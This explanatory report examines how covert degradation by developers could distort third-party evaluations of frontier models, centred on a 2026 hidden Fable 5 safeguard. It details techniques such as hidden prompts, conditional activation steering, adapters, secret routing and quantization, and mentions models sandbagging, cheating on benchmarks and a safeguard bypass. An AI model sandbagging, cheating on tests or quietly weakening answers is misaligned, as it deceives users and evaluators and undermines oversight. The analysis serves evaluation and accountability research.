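# How covert model degradation could distort third-party evaluations of frontier AI models

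## What do independent evaluators test, and what are they given to test?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers test them before release, and so do a growing number of outside organisations. These independent (or third-party) evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, compare models with one another and measure how reliably a model does a given job. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how the findings help developers decide whether a model is safe to release, and how governments and customers use them to judge developers' claims.

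Outside evaluators rarely have a copy of a commercial model. They send requests to the developer's computers and score the responses, usually without access to the model's internals. Their scores therefore depend on the developer running the named model at its normal strength. If the developer secretly weakens some of the answers, a low score may reflect the weakening rather than the model's normal ability.

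### The evaluators

Several governments have set up institutes to evaluate AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began as the AI Safety Institute, whose mission was to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". According to Country News, it gets access under voluntary agreements with the major developers. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The central test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

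METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that measures how far models can carry out software and research tasks on their own. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free usage. The list of reports accompanying METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* marks each report as a partnership or as done with no company involvement. The most recent, on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, was a partnership. Apollo Research studies scheming, which means models pursuing aims they conceal, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Gray Swan, a commercial security firm, runs a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both released that June, reports the company's result on that benchmark.

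Benchmark operators run the same fixed set of tests on many models and publish the ranking. Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into an Intelligence Index, and the ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles and games. Epoch AI collects results, including some from other evaluators, as in its *METR Time Horizons*. University groups also study the benchmarks themselves. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon, working with Anthropic, built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to see whether models would cheat, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, according to the US standards agency NIST.

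### Three aims, and the claim each one needs

Safety evaluations often have to support the claim that a model cannot do something. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but added that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Such a claim is about the best the model could do in anyone's hands. Failed attempts support it only if nothing other than inability explains them, so testers put a lot of work into elicitation, the prompts, tools or extra training that bring out a model's full capability. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, an AISI simulation of an attack on industrial control systems, but AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. Charnock and colleagues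 call a missed dangerous capability a false negative, and they list limited access as one of the causes.

A performance claim has the form "the model scores Y and ranks Z". To support it, evaluators must test every model under comparable conditions, but they don't need to elicit the model's best possible performance. The margins at the top can be thin. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place on the Intelligence Index with 64.9, 3.5 percent above the older Claude Opus 4.8.

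Reliability means doing a job consistently, so the tester has to repeat the same task. An average success rate can hide differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Very high reliability is even harder to establish. METR does not report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because measuring it would require many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

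### From a task to a score

In an agentic evaluation, the model uses tools to work through many steps instead of answering a single question. METR's time-horizon measurement is a well-documented example. According to a review of the method on the blog emptysqua.re, one task is to speed up a Python program with GPU acceleration, which takes a human specialist about eight hours.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. For most tasks, it hires professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then sets up access to the model and tries it on a small development set, where it chooses a scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and feeds the results of each action back to it) and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a larger test set, with six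 independent runs per task and roughly 1,000 runs in all. In each run, the model works inside the task environment within limits on time and tokens (the word fragments models read and write), and automatic checks score the outcome. Software and human reviewers then look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR checks whether the token limit was too tight. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

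To turn successes and failures into one number, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In simplified form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h · 4^(−1/β), which would be a quarter of h if β were 1.

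Each failure pulls this curve down, whatever caused it, and the treatment of a few doubtful runs can change the result greatly. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement, but it could publish the alternatives because its reviewers had found the suspect runs. A run spoiled by an undisclosed intervention would most likely enter the fit as an ordinary failure.

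### Three routes of access

Some evaluators receive a pre-release version under an agreement. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (the finished state of the trained model), a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning text. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. Early access lets findings influence the release, but the time is often short. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Charnock and colleagues argue that three weeks or less usually leaves no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

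The product may also change after the test. AISI found a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Evaluators may also test a special variant with safeguards off. This may be a helpful-only model, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Or the developer may switch off its safeguard classifiers, which are separate detectors that flag requests or answers on restricted subjects. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. As a trusted partner, AISI can disable developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test run this way to find the models' maximum capability, and notes that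 such conditions do not reflect what the public gets. Anthropic saw even its own helpful-only model consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic thought the effect too slight to change its conclusions.

All other evaluators use the public interface on the same terms as customers. This access is well suited to testing what customers receive, but not to measuring a model's maximum capability, because deployed safeguards can hide capability and request limits can leave too few runs for firm statistics. The terms of service can also be an obstacle. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the private test questions for 30 days. Any restrictions the developer applies to customers also apply to these evaluators,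 including any it has not announced.

### Why a score belongs to a served system

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. A served system answers requests by using those weights together with hidden prompts, classifiers, routing between models, settings and hardware. For example, Anthropic built two systems, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on the same weights. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with additional classifiers that catch requests on certain subjects. Caught requests are either refused or sent to Opus 4.8.

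Vals AI, another benchmark operator, scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using the same weights and questions each time. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

Scores also depend on the tester's software and token budget. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the OpenAI model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test program and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt in its network simulation and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit.

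No single configuration therefore serves every purpose. Testing the model without classifiers is more useful for supporting a claim that it cannot do something dangerous, even though the public cannot access that version. Scores from tests with classifiers describe the public product, as long as the developer doesn't change the classifiers.

### Covert degradation and its neighbours

In covert degradation, the developer or provider deliberately weakens some answers without the recipient knowing at the time. Several other things can lower a score in similar ways.

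| What lowers the score | Who or what causes it | Notice with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Covert degradation | A decision by the developer or provider | None |
| Visible refusal | The model's training or a classifier | The refusal itself, sometimes with a reason |
| Visible fallback | A rule that hands flagged requests to another, usually weaker, model | A message or log entry that records the switch |
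| Accidental fault | A software bug or a misconfigured server | Usually none |
| Sandbagging | The model, which underperforms on purpose | None |

The difference between an accidental fault and covert degradation is the developer's intention, so the two can look identical from outside. Sandbagging is also deliberate, but it is the model that holds back, and the developer may know as little about it as the tester does. Some changes are more visible than others. Anthropic's apps tell the user which model has answered after a fallback. Claude Code, its programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log event but left the answer text unmarked, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had done.

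A developer can disclose restrictions at two levels. Policy-level disclosure is a public statement that the developer restricts some kinds of request. Request-level disclosure is a notice, given with the answer, that the developer has restricted or rerouted that request. Anthropic briefly gave the first without the second. Its system card of 9 June 2026 announced limits on Fable 5's help with frontier AI development that users would not see in operation. Willison (2026) pointed out this detail the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic replaced the limits with a visible fallback within 48 hours, after what thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls "a massive negative reaction".

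Seeing each refusal is much more useful to a tester than having only a general policy statement. Vals AI could calculate both of its GPQA figures because it could see which questions were refused. A policy statement alone would have warned it that biology questions might be affected, but would not have shown which answers to set aside.

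## What did Anthropic do with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, the document in which the company reports its tests of a new model and describes the safeguards around it. Section 1.5 described the hidden limits and introduced several other safeguards that users could see.

### The announcement of 9 June

The visible fallback to Opus 4.8 covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Anthropic promised to inform users every time the fallback happened, in a launch post that the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

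Anthropic chose a different design for requests about frontier AI development. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less well, and the user would not be told. Anthropic's examples of such work were building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), building distributed training infrastructure (which spreads training over many chips) and designing the chips. The possible methods named in the passage, which Willison copied out the next day, were prompt modification (changing the text that reaches the model), steering vectors (which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (here, adding a small set of specially trained weights). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and would leave the vast majority of coding work unaffected.

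Some press reports got these facts wrong. Anthropic disclosed the restriction in the model's card on release day, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* says the documentation did not disclose it. Under the hidden safeguard, Fable 5 itself gave the weakened answer, but the article also says the model quietly rerouted requests to a lesser one. Rerouting was part of the cybersecurity, biology and distillation safeguards, which Anthropic had announced as visible.

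The critics had a point that Anthropic did not disclose the hidden safeguard prominently. The launch post's passage on fallbacks listed only the three subjects with visible safeguards, and the hidden one appeared in a paragraph of a very long technical document. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

### Anthropic's reasons

In the card, Anthropic wrote that recent models could accelerate their own development and that it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole. It was particularly concerned about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe these risks were.

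Anthropic's second reason was that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company argued that a technical restriction would avoid helping the customers most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic also considered the restriction in its assessment of alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. In one scenario in the card, Claude undermines research at another frontier developer that relies on it. In the revised card, Anthropic counts the AI-development safeguards as a mitigating factor because they give such developers less reason to use Fable 5 for serious research.

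According to the blog goncalovelosa, Anthropic gave Business Insider another reason, which was to stop "foreign adversaries" from using Fable 5 to speed up their own frontier work. This is narrower than the argument in the card, which applies to any developer with weaker safeguards, whatever its nationality.

Anthropic did not explain why it had hidden the safeguard until it reversed the policy. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statement. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weak points, so the company would have needed more time to make one robust. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and ship it quickly with few false positives. Anthropic therefore hid the safeguard at least partly to release the model sooner.

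### The backlash

Criticism began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from open-source researchers, who often criticise Anthropic, and from people in AI safety, who usually side with it. Some objected to the restriction itself and others to the secrecy.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, was in the first camp. He argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the leading model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that people working on AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. He may have overstated the policy's reach, since medical AI is far from the examples in the card, but users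 could not check which requests the classifier would flag.

Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". He thought it gave much more weight to the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopolistic behaviour. A section heading in the revised card fits his suspicion, as it refers to the original measure as "competitive use safeguards". The heading does not prove a commercial motive, since Anthropic had openly given its ban on building competing models as one of its reasons.

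Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. He accepted that Anthropic was within its rights to downgrade cybersecurity and biology requests openly, and asked why it had not built the same kind of classifier for AI research. He considered a model misaligned by definition if it becomes less intelligent without telling its user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post written the day after the release, argues that AI researchers could never know whether the safeguard had affected their request, because the agent might look as if it were trying its best.

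Goldman also quotes praise for the model's abilities from Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, and Andrej Karpathy, who had announced a month earlier that he had joined Anthropic. Neither defended the hidden safeguard in the remarks she quotes, and Karpathy found the safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy".

### Kapoor's objection

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton University, and his group were evaluating models on AI research and development at the time. He objected that if Fable 5 did badly, the group could not tell whether the model lacked the capability or Anthropic had blocked it.

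A study the group published in August shows how hard it would have been to separate the two. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent received one question and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to produce its own paper, which one of the original paper's authors then graded like a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering, but the human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

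The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. They dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, answered criticism by adding caveats, and rarely started over. None of this produces an error message. If a developer quietly made a model less effective, the model could plausibly fail in much the same way, and someone reading the logs would see only poor research.

Kirgis and colleagues tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic in pilot runs and chose Opus 4.8 because it performed best. They later repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures. They list as a limitation that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research and development. They were seeking access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for future experiments.

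By August, Anthropic had long since made the safeguard visible, but the restriction could still have kept the evaluators from learning what Fable 5 could do. If the classifier had flagged their requests, they would have seen the fallback pass those requests to Opus 4.8, the model they were already testing.

It is unclear whether the safeguard would have affected these experiments. One research question was about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable. Neither involves pretraining pipelines or chip design, and Anthropic writes in the revised card that its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. With the hidden version of the safeguard, however, evaluators and readers of their results would have had to take that on trust.

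The group did use Fable 5 for one job, asking it to improve the agents' scaffold after the pilot runs. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example and did not fix the main problems. The Opus 4.8 agents had similar weaknesses, so this was most likely an ordinary shortcoming. Still, a hidden safeguard aimed at AI development makes even a result like this harder to interpret.

Kapoor's objection is more serious because of what the restriction covers. Automated AI research is one of the dangerous capabilities for which Anthropic has set a threshold in its safety policy. The company concluded that Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, did not cross that threshold. METR had tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some centred on research and development. In a statement included in Anthropic's card, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate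 frontier projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

The limits on Fable 5 do not undermine METR's finding, because METR tested the other version. The limits would have affected evaluators with only public access. Those evaluators could have supplied some of the additional evidence METR wanted, but they would have been testing a model that Anthropic might have been weakening on this subject.

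### How much does a small share of traffic matter?

The best defence of the hidden safeguard is that it affected very few requests. Lambert accepted that the share of affected users was small. Anthropic's benchmark results are also consistent with the claim that ordinary programming was unaffected. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, they scored 80.3% and 80%. Anthropic notes that the Fable 5 scores reflect the safeguards in the released product. Such small differences make a broad loss of coding ability unlikely, though neither benchmark focuses on building frontier models.

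The average of 0.03% over all traffic is much less reassuring for someone who tests AI development. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and these organisations sent an average amount of traffic, 30% of their requests would be affected (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they sent ten times the average, the share would be 3%. Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to choose between these cases, but both shares are far above 0.03%.

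Fable 5's visible safeguards show that measures most customers never notice can affect nearly every run of an evaluation on a restricted subject. In the launch post that Interconnects quotes, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. But when the company ran ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, its cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. It is unknown whether the hidden safeguard would have been triggered as often in tests of AI development.

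### The apology and the reversal

The day after the release, Anthropic told Fortune and Wired that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and developers using the API would receive a reason when the system refused a request. A spokesperson told Goldman that the change might mean more false positives for users while the company refined the classifiers.

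On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card and listed the changes in a changelog. It rewrote Section 1.5 to describe the visible fallback. It also removed a footnote it considered no longer relevant, about the alignment properties of models running under the earlier safeguard. The revised card no longer includes the original wording of Section 1.5, but Willison and Interconnects both quote it at length.

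The reversal ended the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert added a note to his essay praising the quick response, though he thought it did not fully repair trust.

Evaluators had little time to try the new arrangement. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. To comply, the company suspended access for every customer, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The reported reason for the order was a way to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards, an issue unrelated to the dispute over AI research.

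### The conflict with Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a document that describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. The research organisation Forethought argues that the hidden safeguard worked against this constitution. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* quotes the constitution's guidance that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response".

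Forethought bases its argument on the difference between training a model and running it. Anthropic can train Claude to be open about the limits of its help, but it also controls the system around the model and can change an answer at inference time, when the model is responding to a user. The hidden safeguard worked at this stage, so a user with a flagged request would get a weakened answer without warning, even though the training target stayed the same. Forethought concludes that a good training target cannot guarantee how a product will behave.

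One reply is that the constitution is addressed to the model, whereas the company imposed the safeguard. If a steering vector impairs Claude's reasoning, Claude may be doing its best and deceiving nobody. That may clear the model, but the user still receives the same poor answer. Another reply is that Anthropic had announced the policy in the card. This weakens the charge of deception, but the announcement disclosed only the general policy, and under the passage in the constitution, Claude should be open about the particular answer. Forethought writes only that the measure "plausibly" ran contrary to the commitment.

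The worry extends beyond AI research. A company could use the same methods to make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or to make an impartial one favour a particular government. It could limit the change to a small group of users or even one person, and it might not disclose it. Forethought therefore proposes that companies pledge not to use such hidden interventions, and that employees treat a breach as grounds for whistleblowing. It also suggests that companies publish a "system spec", which would apply the promises in documents like the constitution to the whole product.

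### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic has not published any measurement of how the hidden safeguard affected evaluation results. Its 0.03% estimate describes how often the safeguard would act, not how much worse the answers would be. The original passage introduced the three techniques with "such as", so readers cannot tell from it which of them Anthropic used on a given request. Evaluators who tested Fable 5 in its first days have no published figure for correcting their scores.

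The closest thing to evidence comes from the card's section on model welfare, which considers whether Anthropic's treatment of Claude might cause something like suffering. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and that the affected copies of Mythos 5 showed apparent distress. The launched version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard. This suggests that at least the prototypes could severely disrupt the model's reasoning. The distress findings are of little use for judging the launched version's effect on reasoning, because a model can give a worse answer without showing distress.

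Anthropic published results for the visible safeguards that show how often they acted on one benchmark and roughly how much they lowered the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic also reported that 20.9% of the Fable 5 attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% when tested by itself. A similar test of the hidden safeguard would have run the same AI-development tasks with and without it, but no such result is public.

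## How can a developer weaken a model's answers without the user seeing it?

The user of a chat window or an API sees a request and an answer. Between the two, the developer's software can change the text of the request, the model's internal calculations, how much work the model does, or which model answers. Anthropic's hidden safeguard for AI development worked at this stage.

### The path of a request

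Suppose a customer asks for help with software that spreads training over many chips. The request reaches the developer's servers along with the customer's account details. The server usually adds standing instructions from the developer, called a system prompt, and passes everything to the model. A safeguard classifier checks the text, the model's internal activity or both, and produces a score. If the score is below a set threshold, the model answers normally. If it is above, the software refuses, hands the request to another model, or alters the way the model answers, depending on what the developer has chosen for that subject. The customer gets text back in every case, and if the developer alters the answer without notice, the customer sees nothing that distinguishes it from a normal one.

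Anthropic's card describes a two-stage classifier for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. First, a probe screens all traffic. A probe is a small formula applied to the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Suspicious conversations then go to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block. The card describes this design only for cybersecurity, so the hidden safeguard for AI development may have worked differently.

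Anthropic modelled the design on its earlier classifiers against weapons-related requests, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out in detail. In its basic form, the probe computes

p = σ(w·ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations at the current token, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The training averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag. When the probe's score passes its threshold, the second classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

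z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. This makes it practical for a developer to check every request.

These classifiers keep running while the model writes, so they can flag a long task partway through. In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, the flag came after 27 turns on average.

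### When the classifier is wrong

A false positive is a permitted request that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a restricted request that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Using two stages reduces this trade-off. The first stage can be oversensitive because its flags only trigger a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues tested their system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage, a probe, escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 escalated cases. Some of the remaining flags were presumably correct, so the 0.05% is not an error rate.

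Errors are harder to correct when the safeguard is hidden. A user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the request or complain, but one who gets a quietly weakened answer will probably blame the model, so the developer loses the complaints that would have exposed the mistake. In an evaluation, false positives lower scores on tests unrelated to the restricted subject, while false negatives let the model perform some restricted tasks at full strength. Anthropic writes that it prioritized coverage over precision in Fable 5's classifiers to launch sooner, which suggests that it accepted more false positives.

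### A hidden change to the prompt

The simplest method is to add, remove or rewrite text before it reaches the model. For example, the developer's software can add a hidden instruction to a user's request, so the model responds to both while the user believes it is responding to the request alone. The software can do this for a single request, and the developer needs no access to the model's internals.

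A system prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time through the API without a system prompt, and 96% in the Claude app. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the app's system prompt. An instruction to skip checks or settle for the first workable method could plausibly worsen performance on other tasks.

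However, a hidden prompt does not always make a model less accurate. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) told two Llama models to adopt 14 different styles, such as humorous or diplomatic, while answering 171 questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam. The smaller model scored 66% with these prompts and 64% without them, and the larger model scored 87% with them and 86% without. The prompts asked for a change in style, not worse answers, so the result mainly shows that extra instructions do little damage by themselves.

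If a developer uses a hidden instruction to weaken a model's answers, the model may reveal the instruction. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a system prompt to make three models claim to be Meta's LLaMA. The prompt generally worked, but some models occasionally contradicted the false identity.

### Activation steering

Steering leaves the prompt alone and changes the activations. In its basic form, the server adds a fixed vector at a chosen layer of the model:

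h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at that layer, v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found v for refusal by recording a model's activations on two sets of text, one in which an assistant begins to refuse and one in which it begins to comply. They used the direction that best separated the two sets of activations as the vector.

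Their main contribution was to make steering depend on the subject of the request:

h' = h + f·α·v

*Programming Refusal* (2024) steers a model by adding a refusal vector to its activations, and uses a second vector to detect the topic. A switch, f, is 1 when the activations resemble that topic closely enough and 0 otherwise, so the refusal vector is added only on that topic. This can enforce rules such as refusing requests about hate speech, without retraining the model or changing its other answers. If a developer replaced the refusal vector with one that disrupts reasoning, the same switch would covertly degrade answers on a single subject. *GAPS* (2026) lists several later methods that turn steering on or adjust its strength for each input or each step of an answer.

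The effect of activation steering on capability depends heavily on its strength. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 answers from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters were coherent at a steering strength of α = 1, but only 63 were coherent at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5. A developer who wanted the change to go unnoticed would have to keep the strength well below the level at which answers become incoherent.

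Below that point, the published losses vary widely. Sprejer and colleagues also tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool that turns a description of a behaviour into changes to the activations. It lowered MMLU accuracy from 64% to 46% on the smaller Llama model and from 86% to 73% on the larger one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports MMLU losses of about 3 to 16 points at the chosen strengths, depending on the method and whether it steered towards honesty or compassion. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), accuracy on MMLU and a trivia test typically changed by less than 5%.

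In all of these experiments, the loss of ability was a side effect of steering towards something else, so we can't tell from them how precisely a developer could aim for a weaker answer. The experiments show that steering can lower a model's accuracy by more than ten points while most of its text stays readable. The larger Llama model's average coherence score fell only from 4.9 to 3.9 out of 5. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was moderate, at about 0.3, so a reader could not rely on muddled prose as a sign of weaker answers.

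### A low-rank adapter

The third technique in Anthropic's original list was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and its best-known form is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A model's weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. An adapter adds a correction to a matrix W:

W' = W + BA

B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so together they have far fewer entries than W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 8, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

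The developer must first train the adapter, for instance on examples of weaker answers. The server can then keep the original weights W in memory and add the adapter's correction only for flagged requests.

An adapter can do more complicated things than a single steering vector, because training can shape its effect on many kinds of input. It may also do less unintended harm to other abilities than retraining the whole model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model cut its score in reasoning mode by 23.6 points, while training with adapters left the score about the same. That training was meant to improve the model, so the result is weak evidence of how much ability an adapter trained to weaken it could remove. But it suggests that a developer could change one behaviour and leave others largely intact, as a narrow covert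 restriction would require.

### Routing to another model

With routing, the server sends the request to a different model and returns that model's answer. The substitute may be a smaller model from the same family, a compressed or retrained copy, or an unrelated model. Cai and colleagues note that a provider might do this to save money, to relieve an overloaded model, or to restrict answers on a subject.

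The developer can choose which model handles each request, and whether the user finds out depends on what the interface reports. When customers of Anthropic's API opt in to automatic fallback, the response records any switch to another model. A developer could hide the switch by leaving out that record.

How much a hidden switch to a weaker model lowers performance depends on the gap between the two models on the task, which can be small or large. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 scored 99.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% under similar settings. In Anthropic's test of building working exploits for the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Secretly replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 would therefore barely change the Olympiad score but would lower the exploit success rate by almost 80 percentage points.

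### Numerical compression

Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory and speeds up answers. Each value moves to the nearest point on a grid. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, give the usual formula:

x̂ = s · round(x / s), with s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

Here b is the number of bits per value and s is the distance between grid points. If the original values run from −1 to 1, s is about 0.008 with 8 bits, 0.13 with 4 bits and 0.29 with 3 bits.

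Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With the best methods, 8-bit compression hardly lowered scores, and 4-bit compression of the weights alone usually lowered them by about a point or less. The losses became serious at 3 bits, where the smallest model's average score fell by at least 10 points, compared with 1.4 points under the better 4-bit method. Scores fell up to four times as much on harder tasks as on easier ones, so a check with simple questions could miss the damage.

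Later results at 4 bits are mixed. In *QATFactory* (2026), compressing an 8-billion-parameter model after training lowered its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 52.1% to 48.1%. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) also found a noticeable drop with most methods, even when only the weights were compressed. *What Broke & Why*, however, reports no loss on five benchmarks for a 32-billion-parameter model in another 4-bit format. *Mix-Quant* (2026) found that compressing the whole process substantially harmed performance on long agentic tasks, and that compressing only the stage in which the model reads its input recovered much of the loss. The format, the model and the kind of task all seem to matter more than the number of bits.

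Compression is harder to apply selectively than steering or an adapter. The server needs a second copy of the weights to treat some requests differently, so the developer is in effect routing between two versions of one model. Compression is better suited to weakening everyone's answers a little, or to cutting costs at busy hours.

### Less reasoning and less context

Modern models write out reasoning before they answer, and the developer can limit how much with an ordinary setting that the server can change for each request. The server can also shorten the context, the text available to the model, by dropping or summarising earlier parts. An agent that loses an instruction from the start of a long job may then fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

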